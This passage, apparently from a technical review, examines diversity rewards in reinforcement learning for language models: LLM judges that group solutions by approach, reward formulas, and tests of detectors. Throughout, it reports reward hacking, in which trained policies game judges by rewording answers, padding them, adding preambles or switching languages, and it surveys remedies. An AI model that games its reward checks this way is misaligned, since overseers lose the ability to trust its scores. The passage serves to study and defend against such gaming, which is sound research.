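None of those accuracy figures shows that a judge can recognise an approach. Lee and colleagues tested this directly for GPT-5.2, the model they used to group solutions when measuring coverage, on the 80 labelled pairs mentioned in the first section. For each of 20 competition problems, there were two pairs of solutions that the researchers thought shared an approach and two that they thought didn't. The 17 annotators' labels matched on 64 pairs, and the researchers settled the other 16 themselves. GPT-5.2's judgements matched the final labels on 68 pairs, or 85%.

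Lee and colleagues describe the judge's 85% as comparable to the 80% agreement between annotators, but the 85% measures agreement with a settled answer, not agreement between two people. A typical annotator matches the settled answer on all 64 agreed pairs and half of the 16 disputed ones, which is 72 of 80, or 90%. That 90% is slightly inflated because the annotators' own labels helped settle the answers, but it puts the judge slightly below a person rather than slightly above.

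GPT-5.2 got only 2 of the 64 clear pairs wrong, but it got 10 of the 16 disputed pairs wrong, which is about as accurate as random guessing. Claude Sonnet 5 also scored 85% overall, but it made 7 errors on clear pairs and 5 on disputed ones.

With only eighty pairs, a standard 95% interval for GPT-5.2's agreement runs from about 76% to 91%, and its error rate on clear pairs could be anywhere from 1% to 11%. The real ranges are wider because four pairs from the same problem are not independent tests. The solutions also came from base models that had never trained against a judge.

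Training can exploit a judge's errors even when they are rare. Eight rollouts form 28 pairs. If all eight use the same approach and the judge has a 3% chance of wrongly labeling each pair as different, independently of the other pairs, the group has a 57% chance of containing at least one such error. These errors can average out when comparing two policies, but a novelty reward reinforces the rollout that caused the error.

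#### Stopping a judge from splitting one approach

In early trials, Lee and colleagues gave the judge a simple prompt to group solutions by approach. The judge often split a single approach into several because of differences in notation or formatting, an extra verification step, or an equivalent rearrangement. If that prompt had been used to assign novelty rewards, a policy would have earned them for most of the evasions predicted from plagiarism cases.

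Their final prompt lists the differences that should not create a new group: notation, variable names, the order of steps, the level of detail, algebraic tidying, verification and equivalent reformulations. If one sentence could explain why both solutions work, the judge should usually group them, and it should merge when in doubt. At the end, it must review every pair of groups and merge those that differ only in execution.

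One sentence explains all four reworded solutions in the first section: a square is never negative, so (x − 3)² + 5 is at least 5. The calculus solution needs a different sentence. The rule is less helpful for the symmetry argument, because some readers would explain it with the same sentence and others wouldn't. A judge told to merge in doubtful cases will probably deny that solution a bonus. This drawback of the conservative rule seems acceptable, since the opposite mistake rewards rewording.

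*Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) uses a similar list when it compares two sets of answers for variety. Its prompt instructs the model to ignore wording, formatting, verbosity, variable names and extra explanation, and to prefer a tie when the difference is mostly superficial.

Lee and colleagues developed their prompt on separate examples and kept the 80 pairs for the final test. Testing a prompt on the examples used to tune it can overstate its accuracy. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge prompt for a different task that was tuned on a 15-directory subset until it matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full suite of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched them 51.9% of the time.

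### Training against the judge

Lee and colleagues then tried the obvious next step and rewarded a policy for the approaches that a judge found. GPT-5.2 would have been costly to call throughout training, so they gave its prompt to an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, and kept GPT-5.2 as the held-out judge. They otherwise repeated their 3-billion-parameter DIVER runs, replacing the difference score with one of three functions of n, the number of correct rollouts in the same group:

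- 1/√n
- √(3 / (n + 2)), a smoothed version
- 1/n

With eight correct rollouts, 1/√n gives a total of 2.83 if all share one approach, 3.86 if they split six and two between two approaches, and 4 if they split evenly. It therefore favours an even spread as well as a larger number of approaches, much as cov@N does. The 1/n bonus gives each group a total of 1 whatever its size, so both splits total 2. The smoothed version of 1/√n gives each rollout in a group of four 0.71 instead of 0.5, because eight rollouts give only a noisy estimate of how common an approach is.

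The table shows coverage according to each judge, next to pass@32 on the same olympiad problems as before.

| Training | Pass@32 | cov@16, in-loop judge (Qwen) | cov@16, held-out judge (GPT-5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.30 | 2.031 | 2.302 |
| GRPO | 64.44 | 1.702 | 1.786 |
| Judge reward, 1/√n | 65.04 | 1.657 | 1.426 |
| Judge reward, smoothed | 64.30 | 1.786 | 1.499 |
| Judge reward, 1/n | 66.22 | 1.708 | 1.492 |

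All three rewards left the policy with fewer approaches than GRPO alone, according to GPT-5.2's grouping. With the 1/√n reward, coverage fell from 2.302 to 1.426 (38%) by GPT-5.2's grouping and from 2.031 to 1.657 (18%) by the in-loop judge's.

The coverage level from either judge means little alone, because one judge may draw finer distinctions than the other and so give higher coverage for any policy. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which compares a training judge with a stronger outside judge on other tasks, points out that a fixed bias shifts a judge's curve by a constant, so it can't make the two curves diverge.

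GPT-5.2 counted more approaches than Qwen in the untrained policy and the GRPO policy, but fewer in all three policies trained on Qwen's verdicts. Splitting answers more finely can't explain this reversal, because GPT-5.2 would then have counted more approaches in every policy. The gap does shrink under GRPO, from 0.27 to 0.08, as one would expect when there are fewer approaches to disagree about, but that wouldn't reverse the order. In the run with 1/√n, the reversal came within the first few steps.

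The likely explanation is that some ways of writing a familiar solution lead Qwen to put it in a group of its own. Those rollouts earn a larger bonus, so training makes those ways of writing more common. Lee and colleagues don't describe the resulting solutions, so it isn't clear which evasion the policy found. Good calibration might not have prevented it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained policies against judges of correctness and found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test didn't predict whether a policy would learn to exploit it. They also found that blocking one flaw could lead a policy to exploit another.

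#### Doubts about the result

When Qwen, the in-loop judge, grouped the answers, the three policies ended close to GRPO's 1.702, one slightly below it and two slightly above. This is surprising because successful gaming usually raises the rewarded score. The reward added almost no variety on the evaluation problems, even as measured by the model used to assign it.

The held-out judge could also be part of the explanation. Its coverage score for DIVER-TD was 0.24 below Claude's, a difference not much smaller than the 0.29 to 0.36 by which the judge-trained policies fall below GRPO. Lee and colleagues' comparison with Claude doesn't include the judge-trained policies, and they report no human labels for those policies' solutions or for the Qwen judge. A few dozen labelled pairs from the trained policies would help considerably in determining whether the judge contributes to the gap.

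Each reward also had only one training run. Repeated GRPO runs varied little, so results of 1.426 to 1.499 are unlikely to be ordinary variation, particularly as all three rewards shifted the result in the same direction. There is strong evidence that judge rewards failed to broaden this policy, and good but weaker evidence that they narrowed it further than GRPO did.

### Weighing the failure against the gains

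DARLING and uniqueness-aware training reward much the same thing as Lee and colleagues did, and both report success. The table compares how each experiment measured it.

| Experiment | Policy size | In-loop judge | Main evidence | Separate check of approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARLING, general prompts | 8 and 70 billion | Classifier trained on human labels | Quality scores and distinct answers | Related classifier, trained on the same human labels |
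| DARLING, mathematics | 4 and 14 billion | Classifier trained on Llama's labels | Accuracy over 1 to 128 attempts | None |
| Uniqueness-aware training | 7 to 8 billion | Larger model of the same family | Accuracy over many attempts | People, on 20 problems |
| Lee and colleagues | 3 billion | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Coverage by two judges | GPT-5.2 |

Only Lee and colleagues used a held-out model to count approaches. Most of the evidence for the other two methods is accuracy over many attempts, which can improve even as the policy uses fewer approaches. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the 1/n reward produced the highest pass@32 in the table, 66.22, but far lower held-out coverage than GRPO.

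DARLING's NoveltyBench scores are closer to an independent check, but the benchmark's classifier was trained on the same human-labelled pairs as the classifier that set the reward, so the two probably make similar mistakes. If one counts a new explanation for the same wallet shop as a new answer, the other may well do so too.

The best evidence for uniqueness-aware training comes from a manual check by Hu, Wang and colleagues. They collected human solutions to 20 AIME problems, grouped them into distinct methods, and checked by hand which methods appeared among 32 rollouts per problem. The trained policy covered more methods than the untrained model on 4 problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem, the trained policy found all five known methods, while the untrained model found two.

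Four wins and no losses is encouraging but weak evidence, since chance alone would give all four to the same side one time in eight. The comparison was with the untrained model, not a GRPO policy. It also counted methods among correct rollouts without fixing the number of correct rollouts, so a policy that solves a problem 20 times in 32 has more chances to show a second method than one that solves it twice. Lee and colleagues' coverage measure removes that advantage by always drawing 16 correct answers.

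The results may not conflict. Lee and colleagues measured coverage only on problems that every version of the 3-billion-parameter policy solved in at least 16 of 64 attempts, where rewording earns the most reward. DARLING's largest gains came on the hardest of its four competitions. A judge's reward could plausibly encourage rewording on problems a policy has mastered and useful exploration on problems it usually fails, but nobody has measured both in the same run.

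The designs also differ in ways that could matter. Lee and colleagues add the judge's bonus to the correctness score, so when every rollout in a group is correct, the policy learns only what the judge prefers. Under uniqueness-aware training, the policy learns nothing from such a group. A stronger policy can also produce more alternatives, and on open-ended prompts almost any new idea is acceptable. The negative result comes from one small policy, one kind of task and one judge used during training. It shows that a judge can work for evaluation and still fail as a reward, but it doesn't show that every judge reward fails.

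### Possible remedies

Researchers have tested remedies for judge exploitation mostly on judges that assess correctness or general quality. Applying these remedies to judges that assess whether two answers take different approaches is still largely a proposal.

Several judge models might be harder for a policy to mislead than one. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested this on grade-school mathematics by averaging four models' verdicts on whether an answer was correct. The reward became smoother and accuracy improved at first, but with longer training the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. With averaging, a policy can still raise its reward by misleading one judge badly. A stricter rule would count two answers as different only if every judge rates them as different. However, this would also deny a bonus to new approaches that any one judge fails to recognise, and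 it would not help with mistakes that all the judges share.

A developer could switch the judge used in training every few updates, so that a style that misleads one judge stops earning rewards before it spreads. DARLING, uniqueness-aware training and Lee and colleagues' experiment each used a single judge throughout. *Rubric Dropout* applies a related idea to graded rubrics by varying the criteria during training. With these approaches, the policy may learn one style for each judge and mix them, much as a policy trained on a group-based reward should learn a range of formats.

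**Retraining the judge.** As training changes a policy's answers, they become less like the examples used to check the judge. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend updating the evaluator alongside the policy, but they warn that the two can settle into a new form of gaming that is harder to detect. WebRL, a system for training web-browsing agents, trains its reward model on the agent's own recent behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey that describes WebRL, still calls robustness under sustained training an open challenge. The most useful new examples for a judge of approach would be pairs on which the in-loop and held-out judges disagree, labelled by people. The held-out judge could label them more cheaply, but it would then help set the reward and could no longer serve as an independent check.

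**A stronger judge** has the best test results, though again on other tasks. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), policies severely gamed the judges they were trained against when those judges didn't reason before scoring. When the judges did reason, the policies' scores from a separate, larger model rose too. But the larger model isn't a person, and the scores climbed steeply only after 700 to 1,000 steps, so the policies may have learned either to give better answers or to write in a style that both models score highly. *SeekJudge* (2026) has firmer evidence because rules can check whether a computer-use agent finished its task. With its judge, the agents' judged pass rate rose 4.2 percentage points more than their rule-checked pass rate, compared with 25.0 points more with another judge.

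Reasoning alone is evidently not enough for judging approaches, since Lee and colleagues let their Qwen judge use 2,048 tokens of reasoning per verdict. A model like GPT-5.2 may be more affordable as a judge during training than they suggest. They paid about $7 to group up to 64 solutions for each of 150 problems. At that rate, judging 100 training steps of 128 problems with eight rollouts each would cost about $75, although the batch service they used returns results too slowly for training.

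*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) limits how training changes the policy and leaves the judge unchanged. Without any limit, a policy learned to raise its score from a small judge of correctness by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags. Gradient regularisation, which steers training away from solutions where the reward changes sharply, largely prevented this and let a weaker judge match a stronger one. A penalty for drifting from the starting model also helped. This penalty is especially attractive here because the starting model had more approaches than any policy trained from it. Lee and colleagues used a small one, with a weight of 0.001, but the policy's coverage still fell, and they don't report trying a larger weight.

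**Checking claims with rules.** In *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026), a policy for optimisation problems names the strategy it is using, and simple rules check the response for evidence of that strategy. If the evidence is missing, or points more strongly to another strategy, the response earns no diversity reward and doesn't count when the system works out which strategies are rare. A policy therefore can't earn the reward just by naming a different strategy. The same check could supplement a language-model judge wherever an approach leaves recognisable traces, such as a derivative set to zero. It would need to confirm that the solution depends on the derivative, since a policy could otherwise complete the square as usual and add an unused line of calculus.

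## Turning difference scores into a reward

An encoder, a token matcher or a judge can score how much two answers differ, but training needs a single number for each rollout. A developer has to choose which other outputs to compare each answer with, combine the scores across a group, and decide which answers earn a bonus and how large. Good choices block several easy ways of gaming the reward, but if a detector measures differences in wording, they can't make it measure differences in approach.

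### Combining distances across a group

An average of the distances between pairs of answers can reward a few tight clusters, which is why DQO uses a determinant instead. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* gives the score as

diversity = log det(L + I)

where L holds the cosine similarities between answers and I is the identity matrix.

The two measures can rank the same sets in opposite orders. Suppose an encoder gives two answers the same vector and two more answers the opposite vector. Of the six pairs, two have a cosine distance of 0 and four have a distance of 2, so the mean is 8/6, or 1.33. If all four vectors are instead at right angles to each other, every pair has a distance of 1, so the mean is 1.00. The mean is therefore higher for the set with duplicates, but the determinant is higher for the four different answers, at 16 compared with 5.

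This example exaggerates the determinant's advantage, because the determinant also gives four identical answers a score of 5. A determinant measures volume, so it counts two opposite answers as one because their vectors lie on the same line. Encoders rarely place answers to the same prompt opposite each other, so a fairer test would use sets of duplicates at right angles to each other.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which introduces a training method called MoDA, uses a third measure, the distance from each answer to its nearest neighbour in the group. The table compares all three.

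| Four answers | Mean distance over pairs | det(L + I) | Average distance to nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Two opposite pairs of duplicates | 1.33 | 5 | 0 |
| Two pairs of duplicates at right angles | 0.67 | 9 | 0 |
| Three duplicates and one at right angles | 0.50 | 8 | 0.25 |
| All four at right angles | 1.00 | 16 | 1.00 |

The nearest-neighbour measure is the strictest about duplicates, so it can deny a bonus to rollouts that find a method the rest of the group missed. If two rollouts in a group find the same rare method, each is the other's nearest neighbour. With a detector that ignored wording, neither would earn a bonus.

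A score for the whole group also has to become a reward for each answer. DQO gives each answer the fall in the log-determinant that would follow from removing it. In the set with three duplicates, removing the odd answer takes the determinant from 8 to 4, so that answer earns log 2, or 0.69. Removing a duplicate only takes it from 8 to 6, which is worth 0.29. (*Forty Shades of Blue* describes DQO as giving every answer in a group the same reward. That is true of the objective DQO starts from, but not of the version its developers recommend for training.)

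In DQO's city test, the determinant's advantage was smaller than the number of cities suggests. The model trained on the determinant recommended eleven cities in 100 samples, but seven of them came up only once. Four recommendations drawn at random would include, on average, about 1.1 different cities for GRPO, 2.3 for mean distance and 2.6 for the determinant, so most of the improvement came from having any diversity reward at all.

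The determinant discourages clusters, but it relies on the encoder's distances, so it doesn't stop rewording. The DQO paper reports similar results with three encoders on grade-school mathematics and interprets this as a sign of robustness. But every diversity measure in that comparison counts shared words, so the result can't show whether any of the encoders detected differences in approach.

### Comparing answers with past outputs

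R-Zero's penalty compared questions only within a batch, so it missed repeats of earlier ones. R-Diverse adds a memory of past problems to discourage them. Li and colleagues store the embedding of each earlier question of suitable difficulty, meaning that roughly 30% to 80% of the Solver's attempts agreed on an answer. A new question then incurs a penalty:

penalty = 0.5 × (highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 × (mean similarity − 0.25)

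Either bracket counts as zero if it is negative. The highest similarity is between the new question and its closest match in memory, and the mean is its average similarity to every question in memory. If a new question has a similarity of 0.9 to its closest match and 0.4 on average, its penalty is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.15, or 0.275.

The term for highest similarity discourages copying a particular question, and the term for mean similarity discourages questions that match nothing closely but belong to a familiar type. Neither term rules out repetition. An exact copy loses 0.25 from the first term, but a question of ideal difficulty earns 0.5, so a copied question can still receive a positive total reward if the other penalties are small.

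The memory also supplies old questions to mix into the Solver's training data, so that the Solver doesn't forget earlier skills. The table separates the two uses and gives the 4-billion-parameter Solver's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Version of R-Diverse | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 52.59 |
| Both penalties, no replay of old questions | 51.18 |
| Replay and the highest-similarity penalty | 50.64 |
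| Replay and the mean-similarity penalty | 50.60 |
| Replay, no memory penalties | 49.88 |
| No memory component | 49.62 |

Removing the whole component lowers accuracy by 2.97 points, the largest loss in the ablation, but this appears to remove replay as well. With replay kept, the two penalties together add 2.71 points. Either penalty alone adds only about 0.7, so most of the benefit depends on having both. As with the skill-aware measure, higher accuracy is only indirect evidence that the questions are more varied.

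A memory of answers would be harder to design than a memory of questions. A policy can keep inventing new problems almost indefinitely, but a given problem has few workable approaches. Once the memory for x² − 6x + 14 contained completing the square, the derivative, the discriminant and the symmetry argument, the policy could write something new only by changing the wording, so the memory would encourage the rewording it was meant to prevent.

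Counting how often each approach has appeared recently would avoid this, since a rare approach could keep earning a bonus after its first appearance. Each prompt needs its own count, which would build up slowly. DQO's main runs went through their training prompts three times, so with eight rollouts per pass, a prompt would accumulate only 24 answers.

A growing memory has one clear advantage over the fixed set of old responses that Albalak and colleagues used. It would soon include responses in any new style, so that style would stop earning rewards. But the policy could still earn rewards by gradually changing its style throughout training.

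### Deciding which answers can earn a bonus

Hu and colleagues give a difference bonus only for correct answers, which stopped DIVER's policy from writing long, varied wrong answers. Their comparison of four trained models gives another reason for this rule. The GRPO variant designed to explore more had the highest difference scores, even though it was trained without a diversity reward. Its answers scored 0.805 for textual difference and 0.575 for equation difference, compared with 0.702 and 0.477 for DIVER. Yet it had the lowest accuracy of the four, while DIVER had the highest. One likely reason is that wrong answers can differ from each other in more ways than correct ones can.

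#### Quality thresholds for open-ended tasks

A request for a metaphor has no correct answer to check against, so MoDA uses a quality threshold. It trains the model to answer each prompt in six numbered roles, each set by a line in the system prompt such as "You are role 1". A user who wants one ordinary answer leaves the line out.

Before training, a reward model scores five answers from the original model to each prompt. The threshold for that prompt is

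threshold = lowest score + α × (highest score − mean score)

Suppose the five scores are 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 and α is 0.5. The threshold is 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 7), or 5.5. During training, an answer that scores below 5.5 gets no difference bonus, however unusual it is. An answer that scores 5.6 qualifies, even though four of the five original answers were better. With settings like these, mediocre answers can still earn the bonus, although broken ones are excluded.

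*Forty Shades of Blue* compares this with adding quality and difference together. In the table, accuracy is the average over seven general tests, and embedding distance is measured on responses to open-ended chat prompts.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy without roles | Accuracy with roles | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 56.6% | 0.145 |
| Quality only | 63.2% | 61.8% | 0.131 |
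| Difference only | 61.1% | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality + 1 × difference | 67.4% | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality + 10 × difference | 64.5% | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Quality + 100 × difference | 61.6% | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| MoDA | 73.2% | 71.6% | 0.257 |

With simple addition, a weight of 10 almost destroyed the model's accuracy in its roles, yet MoDA's accuracy rose with a weight of 100. The threshold probably explains most of this contrast. But MoDA also penalises length, wrong languages and bad formatting, whereas the additive versions apparently combine only quality and difference, so the table can't isolate the threshold's effect.

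It does show how a developer who tested only ordinary use could miss the damage. At a weight of 10, accuracy without roles was still slightly above the original model's.

MoDA's gain in embedding distance is modest here, but the version in the main experiments, which trained for twice as long, reached 0.482. One of its printed examples is a request for a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. Six samples from the original model all name *To Kill a Mockingbird*. MoDA's six roles name six different books, which is a real difference for someone who wants recommendations. But four of the six titles contain the word "night", and *The Night Fire*, a crime novel, is a doubtful choice for a list of the most celebrated books. A quality threshold can't filter out a weak answer if the reward model scores it above the threshold.

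#### Checking all the text that earns a bonus

To prevent padding like that of DQO's policy, the quality check should cover all the text that the difference score covers. One way is to use a reward model that scores the whole response. Another is to remove all text after the final answer before comparing responses. This takes less compute, but a policy could learn to put its padding before the answer.

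Cutting the comparison off at a fixed length is a worse solution. Hu and colleagues tried calculating difference from only the first 200, 500 or 1,000 tokens of responses that typically ran to 1,600 or 1,800, but accuracy was best when they used the complete response. A short window also lets the policy earn the reward by varying its opening sentences and then solving the problem as usual.

#### Multiplying instead of adding

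DARLING multiplies quality by difference, so a worthless answer earns nothing even if it is unique. Multiplying also increases rewording's relative advantage over repetition. In the invented example from the first section, adding the bonus gave average rewards of 1.05 for repeating the known method, 1.30 for rewording it and 0.54 for trying a new one. Multiplying gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.28, so rewording earns six times as much as repetition instead of about a quarter more.

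With a perfect detector, multiplying quality by difference would do much better. Repetition and rewording would both earn 0, and the new method would average 0.4. But a correct answer that matched the rest of its group would also earn 0, the same as a wrong answer, so the reward would give the policy no incentive to solve the problem correctly by its usual method. Multiplying quality by (1 + λ × difference) avoids this. When quality is 0 or 1, the formula is the same as adding a bonus of λ × difference to correct answers only.

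Multiplication doesn't always preserve quality, either. When *Forty Shades of Blue* retrained DARLING on MoDA's prompts, average accuracy on the general tests fell from 62.9% to 57.9%. With prompts of the kind DARLING's developers used, it was 62.7%.

#### Adjusting the advantage

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) offers another way to put quality first, in image generation. It calculates each image's advantage from quality alone, then increases it for high-quality images that also differ from the rest. The adjustment never changes an advantage's sign, so training can't reinforce a poor image just because it is unusual. In a toy problem with several separate regions of high reward, training with this adjustment alone found all of them, including the one the original model was least likely to sample.

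With a right-or-wrong verifier, this method would have no effect in groups where every rollout is correct, which is also a limitation of uniqueness-aware training.

GARDO also ranks each image in a batch by the training reward and by two other reward models. If an image beats 90% of the batch on the training reward but only 30%, on average, on the other two, its score is suspect. GARDO applies the penalty for drifting from a reference model only to the most suspect images, about 10% of the batch. For text, the same check could flag a rollout that ranks first on embedding distance but near the bottom on number of unique equations. Nobody in the work covered here has tried this with a diversity reward for language models, and it would miss any rewording that scores high on every measure.

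#### Penalties for length, language and format

MoDA penalises answers longer than 512 tokens, answers in the wrong language, and formatting faults such as mentioning the role number. These rules only work against evasions that someone has already thought of, and only if the penalty is large enough. MoDA multiplies its distance score by 100, so an extra 0.01 of distance adds 1 point. The language penalty has a weight of 0.1 for most models. If the penalty is at most 1 before weighting, an extra 0.001 of distance would cancel it out. One model, GLM-4-9B, switched languages so often that the developers had to raise the weight to at least 10.

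GLM-4-9B then began its answers with unnecessary preambles such as "As a model...", which the rules didn't cover. *Forty Shades of Blue* attributes this to a reward model that scores long answers higher. The length penalty starts at 512 tokens, so it didn't apply to a one-line answer with a preamble. Removing the preambles raised the model's quality score on NoveltyBench from 2.74 to 3.30, still well below the 4.14 it had before training.

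A length limit based on what is normal for each prompt would catch more of this padding. It could be calculated from the original model's answers, as the quality threshold already is. Rewording that keeps to the usual length, language and format would still go undetected.

### Choosing the size of the bonus

Published weights range from 0.001 to 100, but they aren't comparable because each method measures difference on its own scale. Even a minor setting can act as a hidden weight. One DQO experiment, for example, added only a tenth of the identity matrix. For four equally similar answers that are almost copies, this makes the reward for moving apart about 12 times as steep. On everyday instructions, the share of distinct four-word runs rose from 0.69 to 0.96, while the average quality of a single response fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

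The effect of the bonus depends on how much it changes the advantages. Suppose λ is 0.1 and a group has four rollouts. In the first row of the table, all four are correct, with difference scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6. In the second row, one of the rollouts with a score of 0.5 is wrong and gets no reward.

| Group | Advantage of the correct rollout at 0.6 | Advantage of each correct rollout at 0.5 | Gap |
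|---|---|---|---|
| All four correct | +1.73 | −0.58 | 2.31 |
| Three correct, one wrong | +0.59 | +0.57 | 0.02 |

When every rollout is correct, the same bonus has about a hundred times as much effect, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels λ.

Hu and colleagues found that DIVER's accuracy barely changed across a range of λ values and concluded that the weight needs no precise tuning. But the cancellation could also explain this stability, because changing λ does almost nothing in groups where every answer is correct. Stable accuracy also doesn't show whether the policy is rewording its answers, since a correct answer is still correct when reworded.

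#### Reducing the bonus over time

Hu and colleagues gradually reduce λ during training so that the policy explores early and concentrates on what works later. Their ablations vary the size of λ but don't test the schedule separately. The cancellation also weakens the schedule, because cutting λ from 0.1 to 0.01 leaves the first row of the table unchanged, and such groups become more common as the policy improves. The bonus may therefore have its strongest effect late in training, when the developer intended it to fade.

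A developer who wants the bonus to fade can drop the division by the standard deviation, as DARLING does, or stop giving the bonus in groups where every rollout is correct. They can also set λ to exactly zero after a certain step. But ordinary GRPO narrows a policy, so any variety the bonus preserved may disappear once the bonus ends.

#### Capping the bonus

A cap limits how much reward a policy can earn through more unusual wording. DIVER's answers averaged 0.702 for textual difference, above its cap of 0.65. If its training rollouts were similar, a typical correct answer would already have earned the full textual bonus, and further rewording would not have increased it.

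The cap effectively turns the bonus into a minimum standard of difference. If seven of eight correct rollouts reach the cap and the eighth falls just short, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38. The policy has a strong incentive to reword every answer enough to reach the cap, but no incentive to reword further.

### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Hu and colleagues argue that their bonus leaves the best policy unchanged. They rely on potential-based shaping, a technique from a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. It assigns each state a number called its potential and pays the learner for changes in that number:

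extra reward for a step = γ × potential after the step − potential before it

Here γ is a discount factor, which is 1 if later rewards count as much as earlier ones. A robot could earn points for moving towards a goal and lose the same number for moving away. Walking in circles would then earn it nothing overall, because the gains and losses cancel.

For a language model, the states are partial answers and each step adds a token. Suppose the potential starts at 0 and rises to 0.2, 0.5 and finally 0.6. With γ at 1, the rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, for a total of 0.6. The usual guarantee for tasks that end requires the potential to return to zero at the end, which adds a reward of −0.6 and brings the total to 0. Every answer to the prompt then gets the same total extra reward, so the extra reward can't change which answers are best.

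DIVER uses the difference score as its potential but doesn't subtract the final score when the answer ends, so the total extra reward is the finished answer's difference score, scaled by λ. With λ at 0.1, two correct answers with difference scores of 0.1 and 0.6 earn 1.01 and 1.06. They were equally good under the original reward, but now the second is better. Hu and colleagues miss this because their proof treats the end of an answer like any other step.

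Several other features of DIVER fall outside the theorem. The theorem assumes a constant λ, whereas DIVER reduces λ over time. DIVER's reward for difference also depends on a cap and on whether the answer is correct. An answer's difference score depends on the other rollouts in its group, so the answer's potential changes as the policy changes.

A bonus can still be safe simply because it is small. DIVER's bonus can't exceed 0.065, and a correct answer earns 1, so no wrong answer can earn more than a correct one. An ideal policy would therefore still answer correctly whenever it could.

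Even a valid guarantee would not prevent reworded repetition. If the original reward checks only correctness, a policy that solves every problem by one method, in a hundred different wordings, is already optimal. The guarantee also applies only to the best possible policy, not to what a policy learns along the way. Hu and colleagues trained their policy for 200 to 350 steps, and it learned from whichever sampled answers happened to earn more reward.

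The guarantee of potential-based shaping also conflicts with the purpose of the bonus, so shaping is not a defence against gaming a diversity reward. If the extra reward has the same total for every answer, it cancels out when GRPO compares rollouts and gives the policy no reason to prefer varied answers. Any bonus that does give the policy such a reason changes which answers are best, which the guarantee rules out.

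### Checklist for a diversity reward

The suggestions below are inferences from these experiments, and nobody has tested them in combination.

| Decision | Suggested starting point | Evasion it stops | Evasion it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining scores | The determinant, with separate credit for each answer | A few clusters of near-copies placed far apart | Rewording that the encoder treats as distance |
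| Comparison set | The current group, plus recent counts of each approach to the same prompt | Returning to old outputs in later batches | New wording that makes the detector count an old approach as a new one |
| Eligible answers | Correct ones, or those above a quality threshold for the prompt | Varied but wrong or broken answers | Rewording a good answer |
| Text to check | A quality check on everything the detector compares | Padding after the final answer | Relevant-looking padding inside the solution |
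| Combining quality and difference | Quality × (1 + λ × difference) | Giving up quality for a larger bonus | Rewording, which costs no quality |
| Penalties | Limits based on normal answers to the prompt, with penalties larger than the bonus they could earn | Excess length, language switching and odd formatting | Changes that stay within the limits |
| Cap | A maximum difference score, checked against the scores of ordinary answers | Ever stranger wording | Rewording just enough to reach the cap |
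| Size and schedule | A λ chosen by its effect on advantages, with no division by the standard deviation | A tiny bonus dominating groups where every answer is correct | Rewording while the bonus lasts |

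## Testing a diversity score before training on it

Nearly every row of that checklist leaves rewording open, because a reward formula can only use the distances that its detector supplies. A developer can find out how a detector responds to rewording without a training run. The test needs a few hundred correct answers and a language model to rewrite them, and it has five steps:

1. Collect correct answers to the same problems and label each with its approach.
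2. Rewrite the answers with increasing strength while keeping the approach, including versions with added material and a changed layout.
3. Compare the distances between reworded answers that share an approach with the distances between answers that use different approaches.
4. Make many rewrites of each answer and keep the one that scores highest, because training seeks out extremes.
5. Check answers that use different approaches but share most of their text, since the detector may treat them as repeats.

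*Towards a Measure of Algorithm Similarity* (2025) gives the minimum requirement that two implementations of the same algorithm score as more similar to each other than either does to an implementation of a different algorithm. A detector can meet this requirement and still make a poor reward, because a new method fails more often than a reworded familiar one. The new method must therefore earn enough extra novelty reward to make up for those failures.

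### Collecting labelled answers

The answers should come from the policy the developer plans to train, since a detector may respond differently to another model's style. For their 80 human-labelled pairs, Lee and colleagues sampled 32 solutions per problem from each of three base models and threw out any with faulty reasoning, even if the final answer was right. They kept a problem only if a single model had produced two pairs with a shared approach and two with different approaches. Taking all four pairs from one model is sensible because a detector could otherwise do well by recognising which model wrote each solution.

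A policy that rarely uses a second approach won't supply many such pairs. The developer can then ask a model to solve problems in specified ways, as Lee and colleagues did to find problems with several workable approaches. They had GPT-5.2 propose four plans for each problem and a 4-billion-parameter model try each plan eight times, then dropped the plans that never led to a correct answer. This method labels each solution with the plan the model was told to use, so someone still has to check that the model followed it.

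For programs, *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) provides two human-written C++ solutions with different algorithms for each of 7,623 contest problems. Language models judged whether the algorithms differed, because reliable human labels are hard to get on that scale. To limit the number of model calls, Jangra and Muresan first ranked pairs by two easily computed similarity scores, one from a code embedding and one from program dependence graphs, and sent the least similar pairs to the models. The collection therefore has too few pairs that look similar but use different algorithms, so an embedding tested on it will probably look better than it is. The labels are also uncertain. When one of the same models labelled each program's paradigm, technique and data structures, it gave both solutions identical labels in 675 pairs (9%).

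### Rewriting answers without changing the approach

The evasions known from plagiarism cases suggest which rewrites to include. For a solution that completes the square to find the minimum of x² − 6x + 14, they could look like this:

| Rewrite | Example |
|---|---|
| Local wording and notation | Replaces x with t and writes 5 + (t − 3)² |
| Layout | Turns a paragraph into numbered steps or a column of equations |
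| Added material | Restates the question, then checks that x = 3 gives 5 |
| Everything at once | A long, numbered solution in t with a check at the end |

Lee and colleagues used two strengths of paraphrase, with three paraphrases of each solution. The weaker one changed local wording or notation, and the stronger one also changed the presentation, for example from compact to verbose. A separate level for added material is worth including, because DQO's policy learned to pad its answers.

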